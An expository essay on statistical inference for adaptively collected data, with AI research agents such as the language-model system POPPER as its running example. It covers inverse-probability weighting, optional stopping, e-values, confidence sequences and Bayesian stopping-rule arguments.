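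Bibaut and Kallus also describe a method that does not rely on the bell curve. The analyst picks a possible set of true averages, simulates the agent's policy many times on data with those averages, and checks whether the actual result would be unusual. The confidence set contains every set of averages under which the actual result would not be unusual. This method works for any policy the analyst can simulate, but it takes a lot of computing. A language-model agent would require especially large amounts, since each simulated run would mean running the agent again.

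Sometimes no correction is needed. In Bibaut and Kallus's example, the ordinary average of a source follows a bell curve if the early phase is a negligible share of the run, but not if it takes up half. *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) reports simulations in which standard 95% intervals, calculated at the end of the trial, contained the true value at least 94% of the time when there were no real effects. One of the designs was Neyman allocation, which samples more from groups with more variable results. It responds more to how variable the results are than to how good they are, which is probably why it does less damage than a policy that favours the apparent winner.

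### Choosing which data to label

Machine-learning researchers have the same problem when labels are expensive. In active learning, a model picks which examples people should label for its training. In active testing, an algorithm picks which examples to label to measure a finished model's performance. Both tend to select difficult examples, so their average error overstates the average error on the whole pool.

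Labelling the same example twice is usually wasteful, so these methods remove each example from the pool after picking it. Simple inverse-probability weighting then fails, because later picks come from a smaller pool. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights that account for this. Suppose the algorithm picks $M$ of $N$ examples, and $r_m$ examples remain in the pool just before the $m$-th pick. If the picked example had selection probability $q_m$, simple weighting would count it $u_m = 1/(r_m q_m)$ times. The corrected weight is

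$$v_m = \frac{(N-M)\,u_m + (M-m)}{N-m}.$$

All weights equal 1 if every remaining example is equally likely to be chosen at each step, or if the algorithm has labelled the whole pool.

Suppose the agent opens two of the four documents from the earlier example. At each step, each unopened supporting document is four times as likely to be chosen as each unopened opposing one. The possible results are as follows.

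| Documents opened | Probability | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two supporting | 53.3% | +1 | +0.625 |
| One of each | 44.4% | 0 | −0.625 |
| Two opposing | 2.2% | −1 | −2.5 |
| Expected value | | **+0.51** | **0** |

When the agent opens one document of each kind, the plain average happens to be right and the weighted one is wrong. The weights correct the average over repeated runs, but they can make the estimate from an individual run worse. In this example they still reduce the mean squared error slightly, from 0.56 to 0.52.

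A good selection rule can make weighted estimates more precise than uniform random sampling. Suppose a pool holds two examples on which a model's errors are 1 and 3, and the algorithm picks one of them, with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. The weighted estimate is 1/(2 × 1/4) = 2 if it picks the first and 3/(2 × 3/4) = 2 if it picks the second, so it equals the true average either way. In general, the variance is zero if the algorithm picks examples in proportion to their true error. Nobody knows the true errors in advance, so in practice a second model has to predict them.

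Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) applied this weighting to image classifiers in *Active Testing*. Their method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision on two simpler datasets, and about half as many on a harder one. They gave every example a minimum selection probability so that a bad prediction couldn't produce an enormous weight.

The precision of the estimates depends on the quality of the second model. In one experiment with little training data, Kossen and colleagues found that choosing examples by the classifier's own uncertainty gave less precise estimates than random sampling. They suspect that the classifier's uncertainty values were inaccurate. A random forest, a simpler kind of model whose mistakes differed from the classifier's, gave the best results.

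In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found that the second model can be smaller than the language model being tested and doesn't need updating as labels arrive. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends unbiased active testing to text-generation tasks.

Removing the bias doesn't always produce a better model when the labels are used for training. Farquhar and colleagues found that their weights improved linear regression. But the weights made a neural network for classifying handwritten digits slightly less accurate, even though the weighted estimate of the network's error was unbiased and no noisier than the unweighted one.

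Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A trained neural network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error understates its error on new examples. Selecting difficult examples raises the measured error, and the two biases partly cancel. The weights remove only the selection bias, so it no longer offsets the overfitting bias. Linear regression overfits much less, so selection bias was its main problem. Testing a finished model doesn't fit it to the test labels, so this overfitting bias doesn't arise, and they recommend using the weights for testing.

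### When the selection probabilities are zero or unknown

Weighting cannot correct the choices of UCB1 or any other deterministic policy (one that involves no randomness). For example, an agent that always opens the top-ranked document opens that document with probability 1 and every other document with probability 0.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest adding randomness before collection starts. The agent could pick uniformly at random with a small probability and follow its usual rule otherwise. If it picked at random 20% of the time from a pool of four documents, its preferred document would have a 0.85 probability of being chosen and the others 0.05 each. The largest weight would be 5, which would make the estimate noisy, but it would still be unbiased. The agent can't add this randomness after the search has finished.

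The bias from a random policy is also hard to correct if nobody recorded the policy's probabilities. In the four-document example, suppose an analyst guesses probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 when the true ones are 0.4 and 0.1. The weighted score would average +0.42, so the correction would remove less than a third of the +0.6 bias.

Analysts can sometimes estimate the probabilities from data. *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026) gives a method for calculating confidence intervals that account for the uncertainty in these estimates. In its simulations, the intervals were 1.1 to 1.9 times as long as those of an idealised method with information that a real analyst wouldn't have. Estimating the probabilities requires data on many comparable choices. An analyst may have few of these for a research agent, because each of its choices may follow a unique sequence of searches and results.

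Documents the agent could never have opened are the hardest case. Suppose it ignores both opposing documents and opens each supporting one with probability 0.5. The weighted score is then 1/(4 × 0.5) = 0.5 every time. Farquhar and colleagues show that this estimate is wrong by the total score of the ignored documents divided by the size of the pool, yet it looks precise because it is the same in every run.

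An analyst who knows that half the pool was unreachable can still calculate a range for the pool's average score. The two reachable documents average +1, and the other two could score anything from −1 to +1, so the pool average lies between 0 and +1. Xiao and colleagues prove that such a range can't be narrowed without further assumptions about the unreachable documents. Running the same agent again would not narrow it, because the agent would never open those documents.

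## Stopping when the result looks good, and tests that allow it

Suppose someone flips a fair coin and stops if it lands heads, but flips once more if it lands tails. Half the time they report 100% heads, a quarter of the time 50%, and a quarter of the time 0%, for an average of 62.5%. As in the earlier example of tossing until the first head, the whole error comes from the decision to stop.

Optional stopping means letting the results so far decide when to stop collecting data. An AI agent does this whenever it requests more records because a comparison is unclear, then writes its report once the comparison looks convincing. Hadad and colleagues' weighted intervals do not solve this problem because they assume the run length is fixed in advance.

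### Testing after every batch

An agent that runs a test at the 5% level after every batch, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, has many chances to get a false positive. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the false positive rates for comparing two equally good treatments, with equally spaced tests and normally distributed results.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 |
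|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. The rate in the table rises more slowly because the tests share data. The tenth test, for example, reuses all the data from the ninth.

An agent that keeps gathering data and testing it without limit will eventually find an effect that does not exist, though this may take an extremely long time. Suppose it tests after 100 records, then after 10,000, then after 1,000,000, and so on. The earlier records make up only 1% of each new dataset, so each test is almost independent of the earlier ones and has its own 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of avoiding a false positive in $k$ such tests is about $0.95^k$, which approaches zero as $k$ grows.

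Armitage, McPherson and Rowe wrote about repeated significance tests in 1969. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes how McPherson later explained the problem with such tests to doctors in a two-page note. Practice was slow to change. When Pocock and colleagues surveyed cancer trials, they found that investigators in 33 of 40 had analysed the results before the trial ended. Of the 38 trials for which they got an answer about stopping rules, 22 had none.

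Optional stopping also raises the false positive rate of tests that compare two forecasters. In simulations by Henzi and Ziegel (2022), reported in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, common tests at the 5% level had false positive rates of up to 15% under optional stopping.

### Planning the tests in advance

The older remedy is to require a smaller p-value at each test to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. Trials that do this at a few planned points have a group-sequential design. Pocock calculated that a trial with two tests needs a p-value below 0.0294 at either one. The threshold is 0.0158 with five tests and 0.0106 with ten.

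Pocock applied the five-test rule to data from a lymphoma trial that compared two drug combinations. At the fifth test, 23 of 67 patients on one combination had responded, compared with 31 of 59 on the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant in a trial with a single planned test. It was above the five-test rule's threshold of 0.0158, so Pocock called the difference interesting but inconclusive.

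A constant threshold is only one way to divide the 5% error allowance between the tests. O'Brien and Fleming proposed a rule that requires very strong results early on and weaker ones later. As *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains, Pocock's rule requires the same number of standard errors at every test, while the number O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires falls with the square root of the amount of information collected. With two tests, O'Brien and Fleming's p-value thresholds are about 0.005 at the midpoint and 0.048 at the end, so a trial that runs to the end loses very little from the early test.

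In 1983, Lan and DeMets made the timing of tests more flexible by introducing a spending function, which sets how much of the allowed false-positive risk a trial may have used by each stage. The number of tests can then change, but researchers must choose the function before they see the results. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, likewise calls for researchers to specify their adjustments for repeated looks at the data in the protocol.

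This approach is a poor fit for an open-ended agent because the agent usually doesn't know how many batches it will need. If it plans five tests and the fifth just misses the threshold, it has used its whole error allowance, so a sixth test would push the false positive rate above 5%.

*Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) adapts the method to tests with no planned end by spending the allowance in a geometric series. For example, an agent could spend half of the remaining allowance at each test, starting with 2.5%, then 1.25%. The total would never exceed 5%, but the tenth test would need a p-value below 0.00005. A series that shrinks more slowly would leave more for later tests and less for the first ones.

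An agent also invalidates an ordinary p-value if it waits for a lucky batch before running its next test, because the p-value assumes that the sample size does not depend on the results.

### Betting against a fair coin

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when there is no effect, and large values are evidence against "no effect". *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2020) explains it as the money a gambler has after betting one unit on a game that would not be profitable on average if there were no effect.

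Suppose the gambler suspects that a coin favours heads and bets as if heads had a probability of 70%. Against a fair coin, heads multiplies the stake by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and tails multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The average multiplier for a fair coin is (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the stake is

$$E = 1.4^{h} \times 0.6^{t}.$$

This running stake is an e-process, which means it is an e-value no matter when the gambler stops. Nine heads in a row give $1.4^9 \approx 20.7$, which passes the threshold of 20 for a test at the 5% level. If one of the flips lands tails, the gambler needs eleven heads to reach 20.

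If the coin is fair, the stake usually shrinks. After 18 heads and 18 tails, it is 0.04. The average over many gamblers is still 1, because a few have very lucky runs.

If heads really has a probability of 70%, the stake tends to grow. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, show that the expected wait is approximately the logarithm of the target divided by the average growth of the logarithm per observation. Here that gives

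$$\frac{\log 20}{0.7\log 1.4 + 0.3\log 0.6} \approx 36 \text{ flips}.$$

A badly chosen bet can miss a real effect. If heads has a probability of 60%, a gambler who bets on 70% tends to lose money very slowly, even though the coin favours heads. A gambler who bets on 60% would have 20 times the starting money after about 150 flips.

A gambler who doesn't know how large the effect is can split the stake equally between the two bets. The total is still an e-process, and it reaches 20 by the time either bet alone would have turned one unit into 40. For the 60% coin, this takes about 183 flips.

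Brannath and Fischer (2026) note in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that the gambler can also change each new bet based on all the earlier results. For example, after many heads the gambler could start betting that the coin lands heads 80% of the time. The only requirement is that, given the results so far, the average multiplier is at most 1 when there is no effect. The gambler must therefore choose each bet before seeing the flip that settles it.

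### Why the gambler can stop at any time

The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality. If $E_t$ is an e-process and there is no effect, then for any positive number $c$,

$$P(E_t \text{ ever reaches } c) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

Suppose the gambler stops once the stake reaches 20, which happens with probability $q$. The stake can never be negative, so the average final stake is at least $20q$. But the average can't exceed 1 in a game that isn't profitable, whatever rule the gambler uses to stop. Hence $20q \le 1$, and $q$ is at most 5%.

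This gambler stops as soon as the stake reaches 20, which is the stopping rule most likely to produce a false positive. Stopping for any other reason, such as a deadline, a spent budget or boredom, can only lower the false positive rate. A test with this property is anytime-valid, meaning its error guarantee holds no matter when or why collection stops.

The guarantee also holds when a second agent continues after the first has stopped. If the first agent stops with an e-value of 8, the second can collect new data and multiply its own e-value by 8, even if it chose to continue because 8 looked promising. Grünwald and colleagues call this optional continuation. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because a p-value loses its usual meaning when someone extends the study after a promising result.

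### Confidence sequences

An e-process controls false positives but does not remove the bias from the estimate. An agent that stops flipping a coin after nine heads in a row would report 100% heads, even if the true rate is 70%. To report the size of an effect, the agent needs an interval that allows for optional stopping.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, develop such intervals. An ordinary 95% confidence interval keeps its guarantee at only one sample size, which the researcher fixes in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value $\theta$:

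$$P(\theta \in C_t \text{ for every } t) \ge 0.95.$$

One way to build a confidence sequence is to bet against every possible true value at once. For a coin, this means one bet against 50% heads, another against 51%, and so on. The interval contains each value whose bet has not yet reached 20. The bet against the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so there is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the sequence contains the true value.

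Howard and colleagues also give a formula for the average of observations with a standard deviation of 1 and extreme values no more common than under a bell curve. After $t$ observations, the interval is the sample average plus or minus

$$1.7\sqrt{\frac{\log\log(2t) + 0.72\log(10.4/\alpha)}{t}},$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a 95% sequence. After 1,000 observations this is ±0.130, compared with ±0.062 for the ordinary interval. A more complicated version stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval over a range of sample sizes in which the largest is 100,000 times the smallest. Even so, doubling the width is expensive, because an interval needs four times as much data to become half as wide.

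In return, the agent can report the interval from any point in its run. Howard and colleagues prove that the 95% guarantee holds even if the agent looks back and picks the most flattering interval.

Confidence sequences also help with sources that the agent chose to revisit. The agent can keep a separate sequence for each clinic, using only that clinic's records. Its reasons for requesting a record don't matter, and it doesn't need to know its selection probabilities, if each new record's expected value is the clinic's true average regardless of what came before. To cover five clinics at once with 95% confidence, the agent could use a 99% sequence for each.

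These results hold at every sample size. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes them from asymptotic confidence sequences, which rely on the same large-sample approximation as ordinary intervals. That approximation is least reliable for an agent that stops after a few observations.

### The cost of being able to stop

Patra and Jha measured the loss of power, meaning the drop in a test's chance of detecting a real effect. They simulated their reading-app study, checking the results after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000. When the app had no effect, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave a false positive rate of 37.6%. Stopping when an e-process reached 20 gave a rate of 2.2%.

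They then gave the app a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations. By 200 pupils per group, the e-process had detected it in 21% of the simulated studies, while a single test planned for that size would have detected it in 52%. By 400 pupils per group, the figures were 48% and about 81%. The e-process reached 92% by 1,000 pupils per group.

Part of the loss comes from unused error allowance: the test allowed a 5% false positive rate, but the actual rate was 2.2%. Ville's inequality covers a study that goes on forever, but these stopped at 1,000 pupils per group. The e-process could also rise above 20 and fall back undetected between looks. Another part of the loss comes from spreading bets over many effect sizes, some far from the true one.

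Early stopping can make up for some of the loss. Half of the studies in which the e-process found the effect had stopped by 390 pupils per group. Grünwald and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that their version of the t-test, a standard test for averages, needed about as much data as the ordinary one, because it could stop early when the evidence was strong.

The designer can also use the whole error allowance, but then cannot continue testing. Brannath and Fischer show this by translating adaptive clinical trials into bets. Suppose a two-stage trial has an overall error allowance of 5%, and good first-stage results allow a second-stage test at the 20% level. This is equivalent to a gambler turning one unit into 0.20/0.05 = 4 and then staking all of it on the second stage. A positive result multiplies the 4 by 5 to reach 20, while a negative result leaves nothing, so no later data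 can make the trial succeed. A gambler who keeps part of the stake can continue, but will often finish without having used the full 5%.

### POPPER: an agent that tests one hypothesis several ways

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, applied e-values to language-model agents. Their system, POPPER, takes a hypothesis such as "gene A regulates trait B" and tests its consequences one at a time. The name refers to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute hypotheses instead of trying to prove them. Each round has four steps:

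1. A design agent reads the hypothesis, the earlier tests and their p-values, and a description of the available datasets. It proposes a new test without seeing the data, then criticises and revises its own proposal.
2. Another language model checks whether the test is relevant. If not, the design agent has to propose a different one.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the code for the test, and returns a p-value.
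4. The system turns the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds.

POPPER accepts the hypothesis as soon as the product reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted false positive rate. Huang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10%, so the threshold was 10. If the product had not reached the threshold, the system stopped after three tests on one benchmark and after five on the others.

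To convert a p-value $p$, they use the formula $e = \kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\kappa = 1/2$, which matches their published example, this becomes

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}.$$

If there is no effect, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average value of this formula is exactly 1. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the product unchanged. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies it by only 2.2, so POPPER would need three such results in a row to pass 10.

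The published example tests whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The multipliers in the table follow from the formula.

| Round | What the agent tested | p-value | Multiplier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the ZAP70 protein binds to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Whether ZAP70 activity correlates with the activity of genes in that pathway | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
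| 3 | Whether genetic variants that affect ZAP70 activity also affect the pathway | none | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Whether rare ZAP70 mutations are linked to related immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The third test failed to produce a p-value. The published product of 30.78 fits the formula only if the system counted this failure as a p-value of 1. This is a cautious choice, because an agent that could drop failed tests without penalty might also drop unwelcome ones.

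POPPER's guarantee requires three assumptions. First, if the main hypothesis is false, there must be no effect in any of the individual tests. An irrelevant test could violate this assumption, because the effect it measures could be real even if the hypothesis is false. Second, each e-value must average at most 1 when there is no effect, given all the data used in earlier rounds. Third, the decision to stop can depend only on data that the system has already used.

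### How well POPPER controlled its errors

Huang and colleagues created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of each dataset, which destroys any real relationship between them. For true hypotheses, they used published findings for DiscoveryBench, a benchmark that covers six fields, and results from a gene-editing experiment for the two immune-system benchmarks. The table gives the false positive rate, which had a target of 10%, followed by the power.

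| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3%, 64% | 8.2%, 58% | 8.5%, 59% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4%, 61% | 34.0%, 90% | 30.0%, 72% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1%, 74% | 26.4%, 80% | 17.3%, 65% |

POPPER's false positive rates were all close to or below 10%. Fisher's method is an older way to combine p-values that assumes independent tests and a fixed stopping point. It detected more true effects but produced two to four times as many false positives as POPPER.

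The relevance check was just as important on the two immune-system benchmarks, where removing it roughly quadrupled the false positive rate. The check relies on a language model's judgment, and no statistical formula can guarantee that this judgment is correct. The model rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly relevant, while human raters gave that rating to 77%.

The results also depended on the language model. The main experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false positive rate rose to 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% on the interleukin-2 benchmark. With OpenAI's o1, the rates were 9% and 3%. All of these models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the error rates of newer ones.

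Huang and colleagues also asked nine computational biologists to test interleukin-2 hypotheses. POPPER's false positive rate and power were similar to theirs, and it worked almost ten times as fast. With so few participants, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

A language model's estimates don't automatically qualify as e-values. In one variant of POPPER, a model estimated how much more likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true. Multiplying these estimates gave false positive rates of 15% on DiscoveryBench and 18% on the interferon-gamma benchmark, because nothing kept their average at or below 1.

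Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, faced a similar problem when they used e-processes to spot agent runs that were likely to fail. They had to estimate the probabilities behind their bets, so they could not rely on the threshold of $1/\alpha$. Instead, they used earlier successful runs to choose a threshold.

Even a correct 10% false positive rate doesn't mean that 90% of accepted hypotheses are true. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, to a system with a power of 60%. The system would accept 30 true hypotheses and up to 95 false ones.

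### When the agent sees the data first

The second of POPPER's assumptions is easy to break. If the gambler could see each coin flip before choosing a side, they would always back the winning side, and every flip would multiply the stake by 1.4. After nine flips of a fair coin, the stake would always be 20.7, so the false positive rate would be 100%. Each bet would look normal in the records, because backing either side at those odds is legitimate when the gambler chooses before the flip.

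An agent can do the same thing with p-values. Suppose there is no effect, and in each round the agent runs five independent tests on new data and reports only the smallest p-value. The e-value calculated from it averages about 2 instead of 1. After five rounds, the product of the five e-values would be at least 10 in over 40% of runs, compared with about 1% if the agent had chosen one test per round in advance.

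This is why POPPER's design agent sees only descriptions of the datasets. The execution agent, however, inspects the data, prepares them and often picks a statistical test to suit their distribution. Huang and colleagues classified 128 failed runs and found no signs of p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a small p-value). The false positive rates on shuffled data also suggest that this freedom did little harm with their main model. But the mathematical guarantee holds only if the agent fixes the whole analysis, including data cleaning, before it sees the data.

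Testing a pattern, such as the hint of benefit among older patients, on the same records that suggested it is not a fair bet either. The agent would need new records, or an analysis plan it wrote before first examining the old ones.

The language model may also have learned about the data during training. Huang and colleagues assume that training was independent of the data, but several of their datasets are public and widely used. A model trained on papers about a dataset might propose a test because those papers reported a positive result. If that result was a chance pattern in the dataset, the test would detect it again, and it would count as new evidence. The experiments with shuffled data could not reveal this problem, because shuffling removes the patterns the model might have learned. Testing the hypothesis on data collected after the model's training would avoid the problem.

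## Whether a Bayesian can ignore how the evidence was gathered

Weighting makes an agent's estimates noisier, and anytime-valid tests usually need more data. Many Bayesians think both drawbacks are unnecessary. In their view, someone who has all the data can update a prior in the usual way, without asking why the agent stopped when it did or why it returned to one clinic more often than another. This is correct under certain conditions, but an agent can violate them without noticing.

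### The stopping rule principle

Suppose two researchers catch fruit flies to estimate what share of a population has white eyes. The first plans to catch 12 flies, and the second plans to stop after catching 3 with red eyes. Both end up with 9 white-eyed flies and 3 red-eyed ones. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, calculates their p-values for the hypothesis that half the population has white eyes. The first researcher's p-value is about 0.07 and the second's is about 0.03, so only the second's is below 0.05.

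The p-values differ because they depend on results that could have occurred but didn't, and the two plans allow different results. A Bayesian uses only the likelihood, the probability of the actual data under each possible truth. If $\theta$ is the share of white-eyed flies, the likelihood is $220\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ under the first plan and $55\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ under the second. The constants 220 and 55 disappear when the posterior is rescaled to sum to one. If both researchers start by treating every value of $\theta$ as equally likely, they both end up about 95% sure that most of the flies have white eyes.

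The stopping rule principle generalises this example: the evidence from a finished experiment does not depend on the rule that ended it. It follows from the likelihood principle, which holds that two results carry the same evidence about $\theta$ if their likelihoods differ only by a constant factor. Fletcher splits the probability of a result into two parts:

$$P(\text{data, stop after } n \mid \theta) = g_\theta(\text{data}) \times s(\text{data}).$$

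The first part, $g_\theta$, is the probability of the observations, each given the earlier ones. The second part, $s$, is the probability of continuing after every observation except the last and stopping after that one. If $s$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, it cancels, as the constants do in the fly example.

The choice of which source to sample next also cancels out of the posterior if it depends only on earlier results. A Bayesian can therefore analyse records from an agent that favoured promising clinics as if the agent had fixed the number of records from each clinic in advance, although each clinic's average is still biased downwards over repeated runs.

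### Why an agent can't plan to convince itself

A Bayesian's average posterior, before seeing the data, must equal the prior. For a hypothesis $H$ and possible results $x$,

$$\sum_x P(x)\,P(H \mid x) = \sum_x P(H, x) = P(H).$$

Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased so that it lands heads 70% of the time. The agent expects heads with probability 0.6 and tails with probability 0.4. Heads would raise its belief that the coin is biased to 58.3%, and tails would lower it to 37.5%. The average posterior is $0.6 \times 58.3\% + 0.4 \times 37.5\% = 50\%$, the same as the prior. A different stopping rule would change the possible posteriors and their probabilities, but not their average.

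This identity limits how often an agent can convince itself of something false. Suppose it gives a hypothesis a probability of 10% and plans to collect data until the probability reaches 90%. If it succeeds with probability $r$, its average final probability is at least $0.9r$. That average must equal 10%, so $r$ is at most 1/9. Most successes would occur when the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is false, the agent's chance of success is at most 1/81.

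The number 81 is the factor by which the data must multiply the odds on the hypothesis to raise them from 1:9 to 9:1. This is called the Bayes factor. In *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, Sanborn and Hills call the general result the universal bound: the probability that the Bayes factor for a false hypothesis over the true one ever reaches $k$ is at most $1/k$. This is Ville's inequality again, with the Bayes factor as the gambler's stake.

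*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) describes simulations that Jeffrey Rouder used in 2014 to illustrate the Bayesian case. He simulated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with effects drawn from a bell curve. Each experiment continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or it had 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of an effect, about ten times as many had a real effect as had none. The other odds were also accurate, so optional stopping had not damaged their calibration.

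### Foregone conclusions and the flat prior

These results require a prior whose probabilities sum to one. A common alternative is the flat prior, which treats every value from minus infinity to infinity as equally likely. Its total is infinite, so statisticians call it improper, but it often gives a usable posterior. If single observations have a standard deviation of 1 and the average of $n$ observations is $m$, the flat prior gives the true average a 95% probability of lying within

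$$m \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

This interval has the same endpoints as an ordinary 95% confidence interval. Mayo (2013), in *Who is allowed to cheat?*, considers an experimenter who keeps sampling until the interval excludes zero. Even if the true average is zero, this is certain to happen eventually, just as an unlimited series of tests at the 5% level is certain to produce a false positive. The experimenter can then report a 95% probability that the average lies in an interval that excludes its true value. James Berger and Robert Wolpert, who defended the likelihood principle, accepted this example but replied that it was misleading only from a frequentist viewpoint.

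A better reply is that nobody who takes zero seriously should use a flat prior, because it gives exactly zero no probability at all. Suppose the experimenter instead gives zero a probability of one half and spreads the other half over a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. According to a formula in de Heide and Grünwald, the odds in favour of an effect are then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}\exp\!\left(\frac{n^2m^2}{2(n+1)}\right).$$

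The table gives these odds when the flat-prior interval only just excludes zero.

| Observations | Odds between an effect and exactly zero |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 to 1 for an effect |
| 100 | 1.5 to 1 for zero |
| 1,000 | 4.6 to 1 for zero |
| 10,000 | 15 to 1 for zero |

The longer the experimenter has to wait for the interval to exclude zero, the more strongly the same data support zero under the second prior.

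Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined in 1996 when a Bayesian can reason to a foregone conclusion, meaning that an experiment is certain to raise the probability of a hypothesis whether or not the hypothesis is true. They gave conditions that rule this out, including countable additivity, which requires that if infinitely many possibilities exclude one another, the probability that one of them occurs equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians, following Bruno de Finetti, require this only for finitely many possibilities.

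Foregone conclusions become possible without countable additivity. Suppose a machine prints a positive whole number, and two hypotheses about how it picks the number are equally likely. Under the first, it prints 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Under the second, every number is equally likely, so each has probability zero. Any number it prints had a positive probability under the first hypothesis and zero probability under the second. The observer is therefore certain to move from 50% to 100% confidence in the first hypothesis, even if the second is true.

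The universal bound can also fail with ordinary priors. Sanborn and Hills point out that it assumes one of the two hypotheses is true, and that the true one assigns a single probability to each result. Suppose an experimenter compares a coin that lands heads 75% of the time with one that lands heads 25% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds by 3 and each tail divides them by 3, so three more heads than tails gives odds of 27 to 1 for the first coin.

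If the second coin is the real one, the chance of ever seeing such a lead is only 1/27, as the bound requires. But if the coin is fair, a lead of three heads is certain to occur eventually, and so is a lead of three tails. The experimenter can therefore get strong evidence for whichever hypothesis they prefer by choosing when to stop. An agent that compares two wrong explanations could do the same.

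### Priors chosen for convenience

Rouder's simulations drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used. This is a fair test only if the analyst believes the prior describes the effects they are likely to encounter. De Heide and Grünwald point out that most Bayesian analyses use default priors, which statisticians choose partly for their mathematical properties.

Jeffreys' prior for the bias of a coin, for example, gives about ten times as much probability to values within 0.01 of 0 or 1 as to values within 0.01 of one half. Someone who believed this would accept a bet that wins 11 cents if the coin's bias is in the first group and loses 100 cents if it is in the second. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use this prior for testing whether they would take such a bet, and most said no.

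They then repeated Rouder's test with a default prior, but fixed the true effect instead of drawing it from the prior. In their example, a new fertiliser raised the average height of wheat from 1 metre to 1.3 metres. With 10 observations per experiment, the posterior odds were slightly miscalibrated. When the experiments could stop early at odds of 10 to 1, the miscalibration was much worse, and the odds in favour of an effect were too high on average.

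Some default priors change during the experiment. A popular prior for regression depends on the doses in the study, so adding three plants to a fertiliser trial changes what the researcher supposedly believed before it started. De Heide and Grünwald argue that it isn't clear what calibration under optional stopping would mean with such a prior.

Default priors don't always cause problems under optional stopping. De Heide and Grünwald describe simulations by Felix Schönbrodt and colleagues in which a default Bayesian t-test with optional stopping needed considerably fewer observations than a standard t-test with the same error rates. Schönbrodt and colleagues chose the stopping threshold from a table of simulated error rates, so they were using the Bayes factor as a frequentist test. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2021), in *Optional stopping with Bayes factors*, conclude that performance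 under optional stopping depends on the model, the prior and the purpose of the analysis.

The objection applies especially to a language-model agent, which usually has no written prior. If the agent reports a 90% probability, nobody can check whether it would accept the bets its starting beliefs imply.

### Whether reliability matters to evidence

The disagreement would remain even if everyone had a prior they believed. Defenders of the stopping rule principle argue that a stopping rule is only an intention in the experimenter's head, which can't change what the data show. Mayo replies that the rule changes what the experimenter does. Someone who tries again after every disappointing result is more likely to find evidence against a true hypothesis. She and other error statisticians hold that a result is good evidence for a claim only if the procedure would probably have exposed any errors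 in the claim.

The Bayesian I. J. Good used to joke that a non-Bayesian can cheat by stopping an experiment when the results look good and pretending to have a plane to catch. Mayo told him that error statisticians regard this as cheating because they require a correction for the stopping rule. She asked why the lesson wasn't that Bayesians are allowed to cheat, since a Bayesian needs no correction.

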